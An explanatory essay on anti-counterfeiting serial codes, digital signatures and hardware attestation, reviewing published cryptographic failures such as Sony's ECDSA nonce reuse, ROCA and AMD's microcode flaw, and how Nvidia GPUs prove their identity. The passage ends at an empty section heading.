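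If the rule mixes the digits in a way the forger hasn't thought of, the subtractions don't reveal it. He has to go back to guessing or copying, bribe somebody, or take a scanner apart. The secrecy then makes forgery harder, although the maker can't tell how much harder or for how long. In the extreme case, the maker draws a random check value for each of the 10,000 possible numbers and stores the values in a table. Seeing some tags then doesn't help the forger with other numbers, but the table is effectively a secret key.

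### The case for a "secret algorithm"

McNeight and Lawrence proposed a secret check-digit rule in a patent application filed in Britain in 1981 (*Method and apparatus for use against counterfeiting*, 1984). They wanted to stop contractors from making more shirts or bottles of whisky than the brand owner ordered and selling the surplus themselves. The surplus goods are identical to the genuine ones, so an inspector can judge them only by their marks. A "secret algorithm" generates the genuine marks, and very few possible marks satisfy it. They suggest a weighted sum like the one the German Patent Office used for application numbers, with the check digit moved to a less conspicuous place. They calculate that a made-up number passes with probability 0.1 with one check digit and 0.01 with two.

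McNeight and Lawrence knew that a forger could work out a rule from samples, and recommended complicated rules. In their example, an even ten-digit number is valid if its fourth digit is 0, 3, 6 or 9 and its seventh is odd. An odd number is valid if its third digit is even and the next two differ by one. Ten per cent of all ten-digit numbers are valid even numbers and 4.5% are valid odd ones, so a random guess succeeds about one time in seven, more often than against a single check digit. A forger who tabulated the digits of a few dozen genuine even numbers would notice that the fourth was always 0, 3, 6 or 9. He could then print only even numbers and would never need to work out the rule for odd ones.

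The rest of their design is better than the example. Inspectors can write down the marks they see in shops and send them to a central computer, so nobody in the field holds the rule or a device containing it. But the shop may sell the suspect goods before the answer comes back. For a faster check, inspectors can carry a reader that contains only part of the rule. If there are two check digits and the reader tests one, a forger who steals a reader can make marks that pass every reader, but nine in ten of those marks will fail when the central computer checks both digits. The inventors also suggest having a computer generate the rule, so that no employee can be bribed to reveal it.

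The central computer also stores every mark that inspectors report and checks for repeats. If the maker gives each article its own mark, a repeat proves that at least one of the articles is fake. Suppose a forger copies 1,000 genuine marks and spreads them evenly over a very large number of fakes. An inspector who reads 50 of the fakes has about a 71% chance of finding the same mark twice. If the forger copies only 100 marks, a repeat is practically certain. The inventors wanted banks to check notes this way, using a computer in each district to store a week's serial numbers.

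Checking for repeated marks works equally well if the rule is public, and it is the most durable idea in the patent. But it only catches copied marks, and a forger who has worked out the rule can print a new valid number on every fake. To catch him, the maker would have to compare each mark with a list of those it had issued. The patent's claims instead compare each mark with those that inspectors have already read.

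### IBM publishes the check

IBM's *System for protection of goods against counterfeiting* (2000) cites McNeight and Lawrence's patent and proposes almost the opposite. The manufacturer prints a serial number together with a version of it encrypted with a private key, in effect a digital signature. It publishes the matching public key, for instance on the internet, and a shopper, cashier or customs inspector uses it to confirm that the two numbers belong together. A label inside the package carries another encrypted version, made with a separate private key, for the buyer to check at home. The subtraction trick doesn't help a forger here, even though he knows the whole method.

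IBM's patent also argues against making buyers check with the maker. A counterfeiter can jam the lines, and the maker has to protect a growing database for as long as the goods exist. The records may also show who bought what. These are fair complaints, but central checking lets the maker see repeated numbers from all over the world, whereas the patent mostly relies on shoppers to notice two boxes with the same number on one shelf. The patent also suggests that the maker might print the public key on the product. This is a mistake because a forger could print his own key, as with Kilcullen's website addresses. The maker can avoid both weaknesses by publishing its key on a well-known website and inviting people to report the numbers they check.

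### Random numbers and a register

A maker can also draw each serial number at random, store it in a register, and accept only numbers on the register. No rule connects the valid numbers, so a forger who has a thousand of them still can't work out another.

European law requires this for most prescription medicines. Under *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2016/161* (2016), each pack carries a product code, a batch number, an expiry date and a randomised serial number of up to 20 characters. Article 4 requires the probability of guessing the serial number to be "negligible and in any case lower than one in ten thousand". When a pharmacist scans a pack, the system looks for an active entry with the same product code and serial number. The pharmacist deactivates the entry when dispensing the medicine, so any other pack with the same code and number then fails the check. Kilcullen's one-off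 codes would need a similar register.

Whether serial numbers pass the test depends on how many the maker has issued as well as on their length. If a company has registered 10 million packs of one medicine with random 11-digit serial numbers, a guess has exactly a one in 10,000 chance of matching a registered number, which just fails the test. A twelfth digit reduces the chance to one in 100,000. Consecutive numbers would fail at any length, because anyone who had seen one could guess the next.

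One in ten thousand would be a poor standard for a code that a forger could test in private, since a computer can try 10,000 guesses in an instant. It is more reasonable for medicines, because the forger has to put each guess on a box and send it to somebody who will look it up. Of 100,000 fake packs with guessed numbers, about ten would pass, and the others would set off alarms. The European Commission also requires wholesalers to inform the authorities immediately if a check suggests that a pack is fake. "Negligible" is a stricter standard than one in ten thousand, and 20 random letters and digits easily meet it.

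Tobacco has the same numerical limit. The British version of the EU's tracking rules, *Technical Specifications Related to the Unique Identifier*, also requires a separate "ID issuer" to generate the codes, and the manufacturer adds only the time of production. A factory that secretly runs an extra shift, the problem McNeight and Lawrence set out to solve, therefore has no fresh codes for the surplus packets.

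A published regulation sets out the whole method for medicines, and its security depends on the list of active numbers. The regulation describes that information as sensitive and cites the risk of harm to public health if traffickers obtain it. A thief with the list could print fake packs with the numbers of genuine packs still in a warehouse. The fakes would pass a pharmacy's check if they arrived before the genuine packs, which would then fail.

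### A MAC or a signature instead of the list

A maker that doesn't want to keep such a list can replace the weighted sum with a MAC, shortened to fit after the number. With a sound MAC, the forger can't work out a new code by subtracting the codes for 2310 and 2311, or by studying a million other examples. The maker has to guard one short key instead of millions of entries. But a MAC can't show whether an item has already been sold, and every offline scanner must hold the key.

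A signature avoids the second problem but takes up more room. Common signatures are 512 bits long, or 103 characters in an alphabet of 32, which is impractical to type but fits easily in a two-dimensional barcode or a chip's memory.

### How short can the code be?

For a code that people have to read and type, ten characters is a practical length. The 26 letters and ten digits, without 0, O, 1 and I, which are easy to confuse, leave an alphabet of 32. Since 32 is 2⁵, each random character provides 5 bits and the whole code 50. There are 2⁵⁰ possible codes, or about 1.1 million billion. If a forger needs the code for one particular chip, a million different guesses succeed with probability

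10⁶ / 2⁵⁰ ≈ 9 × 10⁻¹⁰

which is about 9 in 10 billion. At ten guesses a second, he would need more than three million years to try them all.

A forger has better odds if any code on a register will do. With 10 million codes issued, each guess has about one chance in 113 million of matching one, and a million guesses have a nearly 1% chance of producing at least one match. The maker can restore the longer odds by printing an ordinary serial number beside each code and accepting the code only with that number.

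All these figures assume that the forger has to submit his guesses to the maker or a scanner. If he steals a register that stores only the hashes of the codes, he can hash guesses on his own computer and look for matches. At a billion guesses a second, he would try all 2⁵⁰ codes in 13 days. For a similar reason, a maker that prints a 50-bit MAC still needs a key of about 128 bits, because a forger with a few genuine tags can test possible keys against them on his own computer.

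Check digits are still useful on such codes. If the last of the ten characters is a check character computed by a public rule, a scanner can flag a customs officer's typing error before anyone suspects a fake. The forger can also compute that character, so he has to guess only the other nine, which hold 45 bits. A million guesses then have about a 3 in 100 million chance of success.

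## How have published signature schemes and secret designs failed?

Unlike a check-digit rule, a digital signature scheme should remain secure even when its full design is public. Products have still failed, some because their makers used published schemes carelessly and others because they relied on secret designs that few outsiders had examined.

### How ECDSA signs and checks

ECDSA, the elliptic curve digital signature algorithm, is one of the schemes in NIST's signature standard. It uses a fixed rule, called addition, that combines two points on a curve into a third. A computer can then multiply a point by a whole number by adding together that many copies of it. Everybody uses the same starting point *G*, whose multiples repeat after *n* steps, where *n* is a very large prime.

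The maker's private key is a random number *d* between 1 and *n* − 1, and the public key is the point *Q* = *dG*. A computer can calculate *Q* from *d* in a few hundred additions by repeatedly doubling points. Finding *d* from *Q* is the elliptic-curve discrete logarithm problem, and the best known method on an ordinary computer takes about √*n* steps. For the common 256-bit curves, that is about 2¹²⁸ steps, or 128-bit security. Nobody has proved that the problem is hard, but cryptographers trust that it is because they have been looking for a faster method for ordinary computers since the 1980s without finding one.

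To sign a message, the maker does the following, with all arithmetic modulo *n*:

1. He hashes the message to get a number *z*.
2. He draws a fresh secret number *k* at random between 1 and *n* − 1.
3. He computes the point *kG* and takes *r*, the remainder of its first coordinate after division by *n*.
4. He computes *s* = (*z* + *rd*)/*k*. Dividing by *k* here means multiplying by the number that gives 1 when multiplied by *k*.

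The signature is the pair (*r*, *s*). An inspector who has the message, the signature and *Q* checks them like this:

1. She confirms that *r* and *s* both lie between 1 and *n* − 1.
2. She hashes the message to get *z*.
3. She computes *u* = *z*/*s* and *v* = *r*/*s*.
4. She computes the point *uG* + *vQ* and accepts the signature if its first coordinate leaves the remainder *r*.

The check works because *Q* is *dG*, so *uG* + *vQ* equals ((*z* + *rd*)/*s*)*G*. The fraction equals *k* by the definition of *s*, so the inspector computes *kG* without learning *k* or *d*.

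The signature scheme gives no protection if the verifier skips her first step, which looks like a formality. Java's developers left that step out when they rewrote their signature code for version 15, released in 2020. Java then accepted a signature of two zeros as valid for any message and any public key. Although the code was public, more than a year passed before Neil Madden, a security engineer, noticed and reported the omission.

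### The number that must never repeat

The number *k* needs as much protection as the private key. Anyone who learns it for a single signature can rearrange the formula for *s* and calculate *d*. If the signer uses the same *k* twice, the forger can work it out for himself. He will notice the repetition, because both signatures have the same *r*:

s₁ = (z₁ + rd)/k and s₂ = (z₂ + rd)/k

Subtracting one from the other removes the private key, much as subtracting check values removed the unwanted digits from the secret weighted sum:

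k = (z₁ − z₂)/(s₁ − s₂)

d = (s₁k − z₁)/r

This toy example uses *n* = 23 and leaves out the curve. A real *n* has 78 digits. Suppose two signatures share *r* = 3, the messages hash to 10 and 4, and the values of *s* are 20 and 5. Then *k* = (10 − 4)/(20 − 5) = 6/15, calculated modulo 23. Since 15 × 20 = 300 leaves remainder 1 when divided by 23, dividing by 15 is the same as multiplying by 20. 6 × 20 = 120 leaves remainder 5, so *k* = 5. The private key is (20 × 5 − 10)/3 = 30, which reduces to 7.

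The forger can now sign anything. If the description of his fake chip hashes to 12, he reuses *k* = 5 and computes *s* = (12 + 3 × 7)/5 = 33/5. Since 33 leaves remainder 10, *s* = 10/5 = 2 and the signature is (3, 2). The inspector computes *u* = 12/2 = 6 and *v* = 3/2 = 13, because 2 × 13 leaves remainder 3. She then computes 6*G* + 13*Q* = 97*G*, which equals 5*G*, so she accepts the fake.

Sony made this mistake with the PlayStation 3, a games console meant to run only software that Sony had signed. In December 2010, a group called fail0verflow told a hackers' conference in Berlin that Sony had reused the same *k*, which had let them calculate a private signing key. Other people were soon signing their own software for the console. Sony couldn't simply make consoles reject the old signatures, because customers already owned games that carried them.

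The error was in Sony's implementation of ECDSA, since NIST's standard requires a new *k* for every signature. Sony's signing software was closed, so nobody outside the company could have found the error by reading the code. NIST's 2023 standard also allows a signer to compute *k* from the private key and the message, which gives different messages different values of *k* without relying on a random number generator. This is a sensible precaution, because even if *k* never repeats, an attacker may be able to recover the private key from many signatures if a few bits of each *k* are predictable.

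### Two failures in the open

Debian, a free version of the Linux operating system, had a flaw in its random number generation while its code was public. In September 2006, a maintainer changed Debian's copy of OpenSSL, a widely used cryptography library, to silence warnings from a debugging tool. The change also stopped the library from mixing unpredictable data into its random number generator. The only input that still varied was the process number that the operating system gives each running program, which had 32,767 possible values.

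*The Return of Coppersmith's Attack* (Nemec, Sys and colleagues) cites the Debian flaw as a case of a program that draws its primes from too small a pool. For each type of machine and each kind of key, Debian could produce only 32,767 different keys, which amounts to 15 bits of security, so anyone could generate the full list. Debian also told users to discard keys for DSA, an older relative of ECDSA, that had signed anything on an affected machine, even if they were generated on a sound one, because an attacker could guess the *k* used in the signature.

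Luciano Bello, a Debian developer, discovered the problem, and Debian announced it in May 2008. The faulty change had been public for twenty months. The maintainer had asked about it on an OpenSSL mailing list before making it, and nobody stopped him. This is strong evidence against the idea that publication by itself finds faults. Publication did help after the announcement, because outsiders could see exactly what had gone wrong and, within days, generated lists of the weak keys for users to check against.

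SIKE is a better example of the benefits of openness. It was a candidate in a competition that NIST opened in 2016 to find algorithms that quantum computers can't break. SIKE is a way for two parties to agree on a secret key, not a signature scheme, but its designers had to publish everything, just as the designers of signature schemes did. They submitted it in 2017, using an idea from 2011, and NIST advanced it to a fourth round in July 2022. At the end of that month, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru of the Belgian university KU Leuven posted an attack that recovered a key for the smallest version in about an hour on a single processor core. Earlier that year, Ward Beullens had recovered a key for Rainbow, a signature scheme among the competition's finalists, in a weekend on a laptop.

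Public review found the fault in SIKE before anyone had built it into millions of chips. But specialists had studied the idea behind it for eleven years, and the attack used a theorem from 1997. A few years of public scrutiny is weak evidence that new mathematics is safe. Someone could also have found the attack earlier and kept it secret.

### Secret ciphers in cards and radios

The MIFARE Classic, released in the mid-1990s, is a contactless card used to open office doors and pay bus fares. The card and the reader each prove that they know a secret key, which lets a transport company tell its own cards from fakes. The Dutch chipmaker NXP kept the cipher behind this exchange, CRYPTO1, secret. *Dismantling MIFARE Classic* (Garcia, de Koning Gans and colleagues, 2008) reports that about 200 million of the cards were in use, roughly 85% of the contactless smart card market.

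Two other researchers, Nohl and Plötz, had already recovered part of the cipher by slicing a chip and photographing its circuits under a microscope. Garcia and colleagues used a cheaper method. They built a device for about €40 that could imitate a card, varied the messages it sent to a reader, and studied the replies. They filled in gaps by guessing, correctly, that CRYPTO1 resembled the cipher in another NXP product, whose description was on the internet.

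Once the researchers knew the cipher, they could recover a secret key in less than a second from one or two exchanges with a genuine reader. Someone who eavesdropped on a card and a reader could clone the card. The researchers carried out the attacks on real systems, including London's Oyster card and the Dutch OV-Chipkaart.

CRYPTO1's key was also only 48 bits long. A computer that tries a billion keys a second would get through all of them in a little over three days, but only if its owner knows the cipher, so secrecy made up for the short key while the cipher stayed secret.

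NXP asked a court to forbid publication and lost in July 2008, according to Radboud University's *Security Flaw in Mifare Classic*. Replacing the cards took much longer. In *Ciphertext-only Cryptanalysis on Hardened Mifare Classic Cards Extended*, Meijer (2016) still described the MIFARE Classic as the world's most widely deployed contactless smartcard. Garcia and colleagues noted that the transport companies had a second defence, a central system that recorded journeys and tried to detect clones. A maker with a register of serial numbers has a similar fallback.

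The ciphers in the TETRA radio standard stayed secret for longer. Police forces, armies and power companies use TETRA radios, and the European standards body ETSI approved the standard in 1995 (Wetzels, Bokslag and Meijer, 2023, *All Cops Are Broadcasting*, conference slides). ETSI published most of the standard but showed the ciphers, TEA1 to TEA4, only to approved parties who signed non-disclosure agreements. Wetzels, Bokslag and Meijer recovered three of the ciphers from an ordinary Motorola radio and its software by exploiting programming errors and a weakness in the protected part of the radio's processor. Their full paper, *All cops are broadcasting* (Meijer, Bokslag and Wetzels, 2023), reports five vulnerabilities and calls two of them critical.

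One of the critical flaws is in TEA1, a cipher that accepts an 80-bit key but immediately shrinks it to 32 bits. The researchers tried every 32-bit key in 52 seconds on a consumer graphics card. At that speed, trying every 80-bit key would take about 460 million years. An eavesdropper could read TEA1 traffic and forge messages. Meijer and colleagues consider the weakening deliberate. The non-disclosure agreements kept buyers from learning about it, but a hostile government could probably have obtained the specification.

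Meijer and colleagues write that anyone could have deduced one of TETRA's two critical flaws from the public part of the standard. This flaw lets an attacker make a radio encrypt different messages with the same stream of key bits. The usual explanation, quoted in *Encryption Backdoor in Military/Police Radios* (Schneier, 2025), is that the flaws stayed unknown because the algorithms were secret, but that accounts only for the critical flaw in TEA1. Meijer and colleagues suspect that the closed ciphers discouraged researchers from looking at TETRA at all. If they are right, hiding one component also reduced scrutiny of the published ones.

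ETSI (2023) then announced that the committee in charge had reached full consensus to publish all the radio ciphers, the four original ones and three more from 2022, along with the authentication methods. It explained that secret algorithms had been common practice in the early 1990s, and that public scrutiny lets people find flaws in an algorithm before it is widely used. The original ciphers appeared the following July in ETSI's *TETRA Air Interface Security, Algorithms Specifications* (2024).

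Outsiders could now study the rest of the family. Alich, Askeland and colleagues (2024) published the first in-depth public analysis of TEA3, which emergency services outside Europe use. The part of the cipher that processes the 80-bit key splits into two 40-bit halves, which at first glance looks like an intentional weakness. Another version of the analysis, *Observations on TETRA Encryption Algorithm TEA-3*, reports that the team couldn't turn this into a practical attack.

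The same researchers call TEA1, TEA4 and TEA7 obviously weakened. TEA4's effective key is 56 bits, according to *Cryptanalysis of TETRA Encryption Algorithms Episode 1*. ETSI introduced TEA7 in 2022, so it was still adding weakened secret ciphers more than 25 years after it approved the standard.

### Secret code around public signatures

Chipmakers today rarely invent their own signature scheme. They are more likely to adopt a published one without disclosing how their product uses it. Infineon, a German chipmaker, did this with the RSA scheme. An RSA public key contains the product of two large secret primes, and anyone who finds them can sign as the key's owner.

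Finding random primes is slow on a small chip. Infineon's software library built them from a fixed pattern with a few random parts, probably to save time. For a 512-bit key, this cut the pool of possible primes from about 2²⁵⁶ to 2⁹⁹. Nemec and colleagues had no access to the library's code. They generated a large number of keys on Infineon's cards, noticed odd statistics in them, and reconstructed the pattern from the keys alone.

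The researchers could use the pattern to compute a private key from the public key alone. They estimated that, in the worst case, this would take a single processor core less than three months for a 1024-bit key and 100 years for a 2048-bit key. The work is easy to split across cores, so a forger who rents a thousand of them could break a 2048-bit key in about five weeks at most. Infineon's chips went into identity cards, passports and the security modules of PCs. The researchers estimated that at least tens of millions of devices had the flaw.

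The flaw, later named ROCA, had been in Infineon's code since 2012 at the latest. Nemec and colleagues told Infineon in February 2017 and the public in October. Many owners couldn't install a fix because the library was in read-only memory. The damage was uneven, and the researchers found only 15 weak keys among more than 100 million website certificates and none among the keys that countries use to sign electronic passports.

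Experts had examined Infineon's library under two official certification schemes, and it passed both. Nemec and colleagues criticize the certification process for rewarding secrecy, because it gives a product extra points when its design would be hard for attackers to obtain. Joye and Paillier had published a similar method for smartcards that doesn't have the flaw, because it picks a random number where Infineon used a constant.

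AMD's mistake was in how its processors checked signatures, not in how it made keys. Microcode is the lowest level of software in a processor. AMD issues signed patches for it, and the processor should refuse patches from anybody else. The Google team that found the flaw explained that AMD's processors used a message authentication code (MAC) where a signature check needs a hash (quoted in Solar Designer, 2025, *AMD Microcode Signature Verification Vulnerability*, a message to a security mailing list).

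A good hash function makes it infeasible for anyone to find two inputs with the same output. A MAC offers this protection only against people who lack its key. Someone with the key can alter a patch and then adjust it until its output matches that of a genuine patch, so AMD's signature is valid for both. Every processor had to contain the key to check patches, so extracting it from one processor exposed all the others that shared it. Google's researchers found that the key in an old Zen 1 processor was an example from a NIST publication, and that AMD had kept using it until at least Zen 4.

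The team produced microcode patches that AMD had never signed but that its processors accepted. AMD says the flaw, catalogued as CVE-2024-56161, could let someone with administrator rights load malicious microcode and compromise a virtual machine running under SEV-SNP. SEV-SNP is AMD's trusted execution environment, a processor feature that isolates a computation from the machine's owner. A cloud company has administrator rights on its own servers, so a customer who relied on SEV-SNP to keep model weights from the company would have lost that protection.

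Zen 1 processors went on sale in 2017, so the flaw stood for more than seven years before Google reported it in September 2024. AMD gave its customers a fix in December, and the public announcement followed on 3 February 2025. AMD later added Zen 5 processors to its list of affected processors, according to Tom's Hardware's *AMD Zen 5 CPUs also affected by microcode vulnerability*. MiTAC's *AMD CPU Microcode Signature Verification Vulnerability* (2025) relays AMD's statement that it had received no reports of real attacks. The fix replaces the MAC with what Google calls a custom secure hash function, and the processor's attestation report shows customers whether the fix is installed.

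AMD combined a public signature scheme and a public MAC incorrectly, and outsiders had to reverse engineer the processor to discover the error. A published description of the design would probably have exposed it early, because textbooks explain the difference between a MAC and a hash. The blog Unmitigated Risk lists the flaw in the same timeline as the 2025 extraction of attestation keys from processors, although the signature check in that case was sound.

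### Counting the failures fairly

Set side by side, the cases seem to favour openness:

| Case | Could outsiders read the method? | How long the flaw stood | Could the maker repair products in use? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debian | Yes | 20 months | Yes, but users also had to replace their keys |
| SIKE | Yes | About 5 years after submission | Hardly any existed outside trials |
| MIFARE Classic | No | More than 10 years | No, customers needed different cards |
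| TETRA's TEA1 | No | More than 20 years | No, users had to change cipher or add another layer |
| ROCA | No | At least 5 years | Often not, though owners could import sound keys |
| AMD microcode | Only its building blocks | More than 7 years | Yes, with new firmware |

These cases are a poor sample, however. Nobody knows how many secret schemes work, because the ones that do never make the news and their owners have no reason to announce them. Researchers also prefer famous closed products, because breaking one gets them a conference paper. Old flaws turn up in open code too. A serious one in Bash, a program found on most Linux computers, lasted from 1989 to 2014.

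The record also leaves out secret schemes that were broken quietly. After Meijer and colleagues extracted the TETRA ciphers, they learned that researchers at Ruhr University Bochum had obtained two of them from an anonymous source and found the same fault in TEA1. The Bochum group didn't intend to publish. Criminals who profit from a flaw have even less reason to disclose it. The published cases therefore understate both the successes and the failures of secrecy by an unknown amount.

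TETRA's ciphers are a slightly better sample because ETSI published the whole family, not just the broken ones. Three of the seven turned out to be weakened. But Meijer and colleagues recommended that TEA1's users switch to TEA2, and TEA3 has so far withstood practical attack. Like the NSA's Skipjack, these two suggest that a competent team can design a sound cipher in secret. However, TEA1 and TEA2 looked equally good to buyers while both were secret.

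Engineers make mistakes when they turn a sound scheme into a product, whether or not the code is public. Java and Debian had faults in code that anyone could read, and these were similar to the faults at Sony, Infineon and AMD. It is therefore not quite fair to blame the published schemes that those three companies used, as a supporter of secrecy might, or the parts they kept secret, as a supporter of openness would.

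Although the record is biased, it shows that small research teams can uncover hidden methods. They did so in four mass-market products, with a €40 device in one case and without opening the product in another. A chipmaker that expects its method to stay hidden needs a reason to think its product is different. Hiding the method may delay an attacker, but the maker keeps selling faulty devices in the meantime.

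These attacks exploited faults in random numbers, key generation and the code that checks signatures. None of them solved the mathematical problem behind ECDSA, or behind RSA with properly chosen primes. A maker that announces its tags use ECDSA has therefore published the part least likely to fail. It would gain more by also publishing how it generates its keys and the code that checks its tags.

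### Replacing ECDSA before quantum computers arrive

Quantum computers are the one known threat to the mathematics. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a quantum computer could solve the discrete logarithm problem and factor large numbers efficiently. A sufficiently large one could compute *d* from *Q* and recover the private key of any maker that uses ECDSA or RSA. No such machine is publicly known, but estimates of the size required are falling. In 2019 Craig Gidney and Martin Ekerå estimated that breaking a 2048-bit RSA key would take 20 million qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer. In 2025 Gidney lowered the figure to under a million. ECDSA would probably be broken before RSA, because its keys are much shorter.

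A forger with such a machine would need only the maker's published root key, not a collection of old tags, to sign as many fake chips as he liked. Secret-key tags could survive this attack, since a MAC with a long key has no public half to attack, but only holders of the key could check a chip. New signature schemes resist the attack and still let anyone check a chip, and NIST has published standards for them.

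NIST finalised two in August 2024. ML-DSA relies on the difficulty of finding short vectors in grids with hundreds of dimensions. SLH-DSA relies only on hash functions, which cryptographers understand better, but its signatures are larger and slower to make. The sizes below are in bytes and refer to the smallest approved version of each:

| Scheme | Public key | Signature |
|---|---|---|
| ECDSA (256-bit curve) | 64 | 64 |
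| ML-DSA-44 | 1,312 | 2,420 |
| SLH-DSA-128s | 32 | 7,856 |

All of these fit easily in a chip's memory but are awkward on a printed label. The largest QR code holds 2,953 bytes, so an ML-DSA signature leaves little room for anything else and an SLH-DSA signature doesn't fit. NIST also selected Falcon, whose signatures are much shorter than ML-DSA's, but didn't include it in the 2024 release.

NIST had already approved two other hash-based schemes, LMS and XMSS, for firmware and similar uses in 2020. Each uses a large stock of keys, each of which can safely sign only once. If a maker restores its signing computer from an old backup and reuses a key, a forger may be able to sign new messages with it. The danger resembles Sony's repeated *k*, and a maker has to design its signing procedure to prevent reuse.

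A NIST draft from November 2024 would end approval of ECDSA and RSA signatures after 2035. A chip sold in 2026 could still be in a data centre then, and if its root public key is in read-only memory, nobody can replace the key. Switching to ML-DSA alone is also risky, because SIKE and Rainbow looked promising until researchers broke them. A cautious maker can sign each chip with both ECDSA and ML-DSA and tell inspectors to require both signatures. A forger would then have to break both schemes, and the ECDSA signature adds only 64 bytes.

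## How does an AI accelerator prove its identity, and how much of the proof is public?

Nvidia's data-centre GPUs already carry signing keys, and the method for checking their signatures is public. Nvidia built this system for confidential computing, which lets a customer run a model on a cloud company's machines without the company seeing the model or the data. The customer first needs proof that the machine contains a real Nvidia GPU with its protections switched on. This proof also works as a provenance tag.

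The first GPU with this feature was Nvidia's H100, from the Hopper generation. It has to work alongside an AMD or Intel processor, which runs the customer's program in a confidential virtual machine (a TEE that holds a whole virtual computer). A program in the virtual machine, called the verifier, checks the GPU before the customer sends it anything valuable.

### One attestation from start to finish

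Suppose a customer rents an H100 chip, number 40715, from a cloud company she doesn't trust. The proof begins at the factory, where Nvidia burns a unique private key into the chip's fuses, which nobody can reset. Nvidia keeps the matching public key, a point on a 384-bit elliptic curve, and issues a certificate for it. The certificate isn't secret, so a forger can copy it and etch 40715 on the lid of an older chip, but that chip lacks the private key and can't produce a signature that matches the certificate.

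When the GPU starts, each piece of firmware (the software that runs on the chip's own small controllers) needs a valid Nvidia signature to run. This secure boot stops the cloud company from installing its own firmware to sign false reports. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) adds that the hardware then blocks changes to the firmware until the next reset, so nobody can swap it after the check.

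*Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, IBM Research and Ohio State University, 2026) describes how the GPU then mixes its fused secret with hashes of certain firmware to derive a second key pair, the attestation key. The identity key signs a certificate for the attestation key, and the attestation key signs the reports. If that firmware changes, the GPU derives a different attestation key, which the old certificate does not cover.

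The verifier now sends a random 32-byte number as its challenge, so the cloud company can't replay a recorded report.

To check the report's signature, the verifier collects a chain of five certificates. The GPU supplies the certificates for its attestation key and its identity key. Nvidia's driver, the software that operates the GPU, supplies the three above them, up to Nvidia's root certificate. The verifier replaces the root certificate it receives with its own copy, because someone who had tampered with the driver could otherwise send a complete chain ending in a root they had made.

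The verifier also asks an Nvidia server whether the company has revoked any of the certificates. Only this step helps against a stolen identity key, and only once Nvidia knows about the theft. Nvidia can't wait for the certificates to expire, because the GPU's certificates in a sample result from Intel's (2026) guide to its attestation service are valid until 31 December 9999. In the same sample, the server's answer includes a fresh random number, which prevents an attacker from replaying an answer from before the revocation.

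The report holds 64 records, each with a hash of one component, such as a piece of firmware or a configuration. The verifier checks the signature and the random number, then downloads Nvidia's reference values, which are lists of the hashes that official versions should produce. Nvidia signs these lists too, so an attacker can't add a hash. Comparing the report's hashes with the lists catches old firmware with known flaws, which might still pass secure boot because Nvidia signed it. The report also shows whether the GPU is in a developer mode that switches off the protections.

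If everything matches, the customer marks the GPU as ready, which Nvidia requires her to do explicitly before it will run confidential work.

A pass doesn't cover everything on the machine. A user of Nvidia's developer forum modified part of the driver, loaded it, and found that the GPU still passed, even though one set of reference values is labeled "driver". According to a reply in the thread *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, those values cover the firmware that the driver loads onto the GPU, not the driver itself. The customer has to check the driver through the CPU's own attestation. A pass also doesn't prove that the GPU that signed the report is the one doing the customer's work. The TEE.fail attack exploited this gap in 2025.

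### Checking locally or asking Nvidia

The customer can run the verifier on her own virtual machine or send the evidence to Nvidia's Remote Attestation Service, which makes the comparisons and returns a signed result. According to Nvidia's *Introduction* to the service, it runs in an attested TEE in the cloud and collects customers' IP addresses and the unique identities of their GPUs.

Local checking still depends partly on Nvidia. Nvidia's *Attestation using Local Verifier* lists two online services that the local program uses, one for reference values and one for revocations. A customer without an internet connection can use stored copies, but Nvidia warns that these may be out of date. If Nvidia revokes a stolen key on Tuesday, a GPU with that key still passes a check against Monday's data. Nvidia's *Customer-Managed Attestation* describes Trust Outpost, which large customers can install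 to store the data on their premises under an agreement with Nvidia.

Nvidia's *Integration Options* rates the remote service "Highest" for security and the other two options "High". Remote checking avoids stale data, but both remote and local checking require trusting Nvidia. Whoever controls Nvidia's root key could certify a fake chip that would pass either check.

The remote service is more useful when the result has to convince somebody else. An export inspector has little reason to believe a printout from a suspect's computer, but she can verify Nvidia's signature on a remote result. She could also send the GPU a challenge and check its report on her own computer, because the checking software and the root certificate are public. If the checking method were secret, she would have to rely on Nvidia's result.

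Central checking also shows Nvidia who is checking which GPU and from where. If customers on two continents received reports from the same chip within a minute, at least one of the reports would have been relayed or signed with a copied key. Nvidia could look for such cases while keeping the whole method public, which would fit Pavlovic's advice to study the attacker. Its privacy notice lists only providing the service, security, debugging and troubleshooting as uses of the data. Customers who check locally still reveal some of this information, because a standard revocation query identifies the certificate.

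Intel depends on Nvidia to verify Nvidia GPUs. Its Trust Authority service verifies reports from Intel processors itself but normally forwards the GPU's evidence to Nvidia. If Nvidia's service is unavailable, the customer gets an error. Intel also offers a local GPU verifier, but it still needs Nvidia's reference values and revocation data.

### What outsiders can read

Nvidia can publish most of the checking procedure because a forger who knows all of it still lacks a fused key. The published reference values even tell him exactly which hashes a convincing report should contain, but he can't sign it. The inside of the GPU is much less open:

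| Part | Can outsiders read it? | What they can do |
|---|---|---|
| Attestation protocol | Yes, it follows published standards | Write their own verifier |
| Checking software | Yes, the source code is public | Read and change every test |
| Root certificate | Yes | Check Nvidia's signatures themselves |
| Reference values | Yes, though some fields lack documentation | Confirm that the firmware is an official version |
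| Kernel driver, which connects the operating system to the GPU | Yes, the source code is public | Record what it sends to the GPU |
| CUDA user-mode driver, which launches computations | No, only the finished program | Watch its dealings with other software |
| GPU firmware | Mostly not | Compare its hashes with the reference values |
| Design of the security controllers | Only in outline, from patents, talks and white papers | Test it from outside |

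The checking software began as a set of Python tools called nvTrust. Its successor, the Attestation SDK, is also open source, and Nvidia says it can attest GPUs outside confidential mode. This matters for provenance because a buyer may want to know who made a chip without running anything confidential on it.

The reference values are also easy to get. The IETF's *NVIDIA endorsement distribution API*, a wiki page, gives one web request that lists every available set of values and another that downloads a chosen set. The page's example, for one of Nvidia's network cards, includes a field that the card's documentation doesn't explain, so readers have to look up its meaning in the manual of a different Nvidia product.

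A customer can use a reference value to check which firmware is running, but not what the firmware does. If Nvidia releases a version with a serious flaw, the reference value is the hash of that version, and every GPU running it passes the check until Nvidia withdraws it. The forum user asked whether he could reproduce the measurements without querying a GPU, which would have let him connect the hashes to particular files. The reply didn't answer that question.

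### Working out the closed parts

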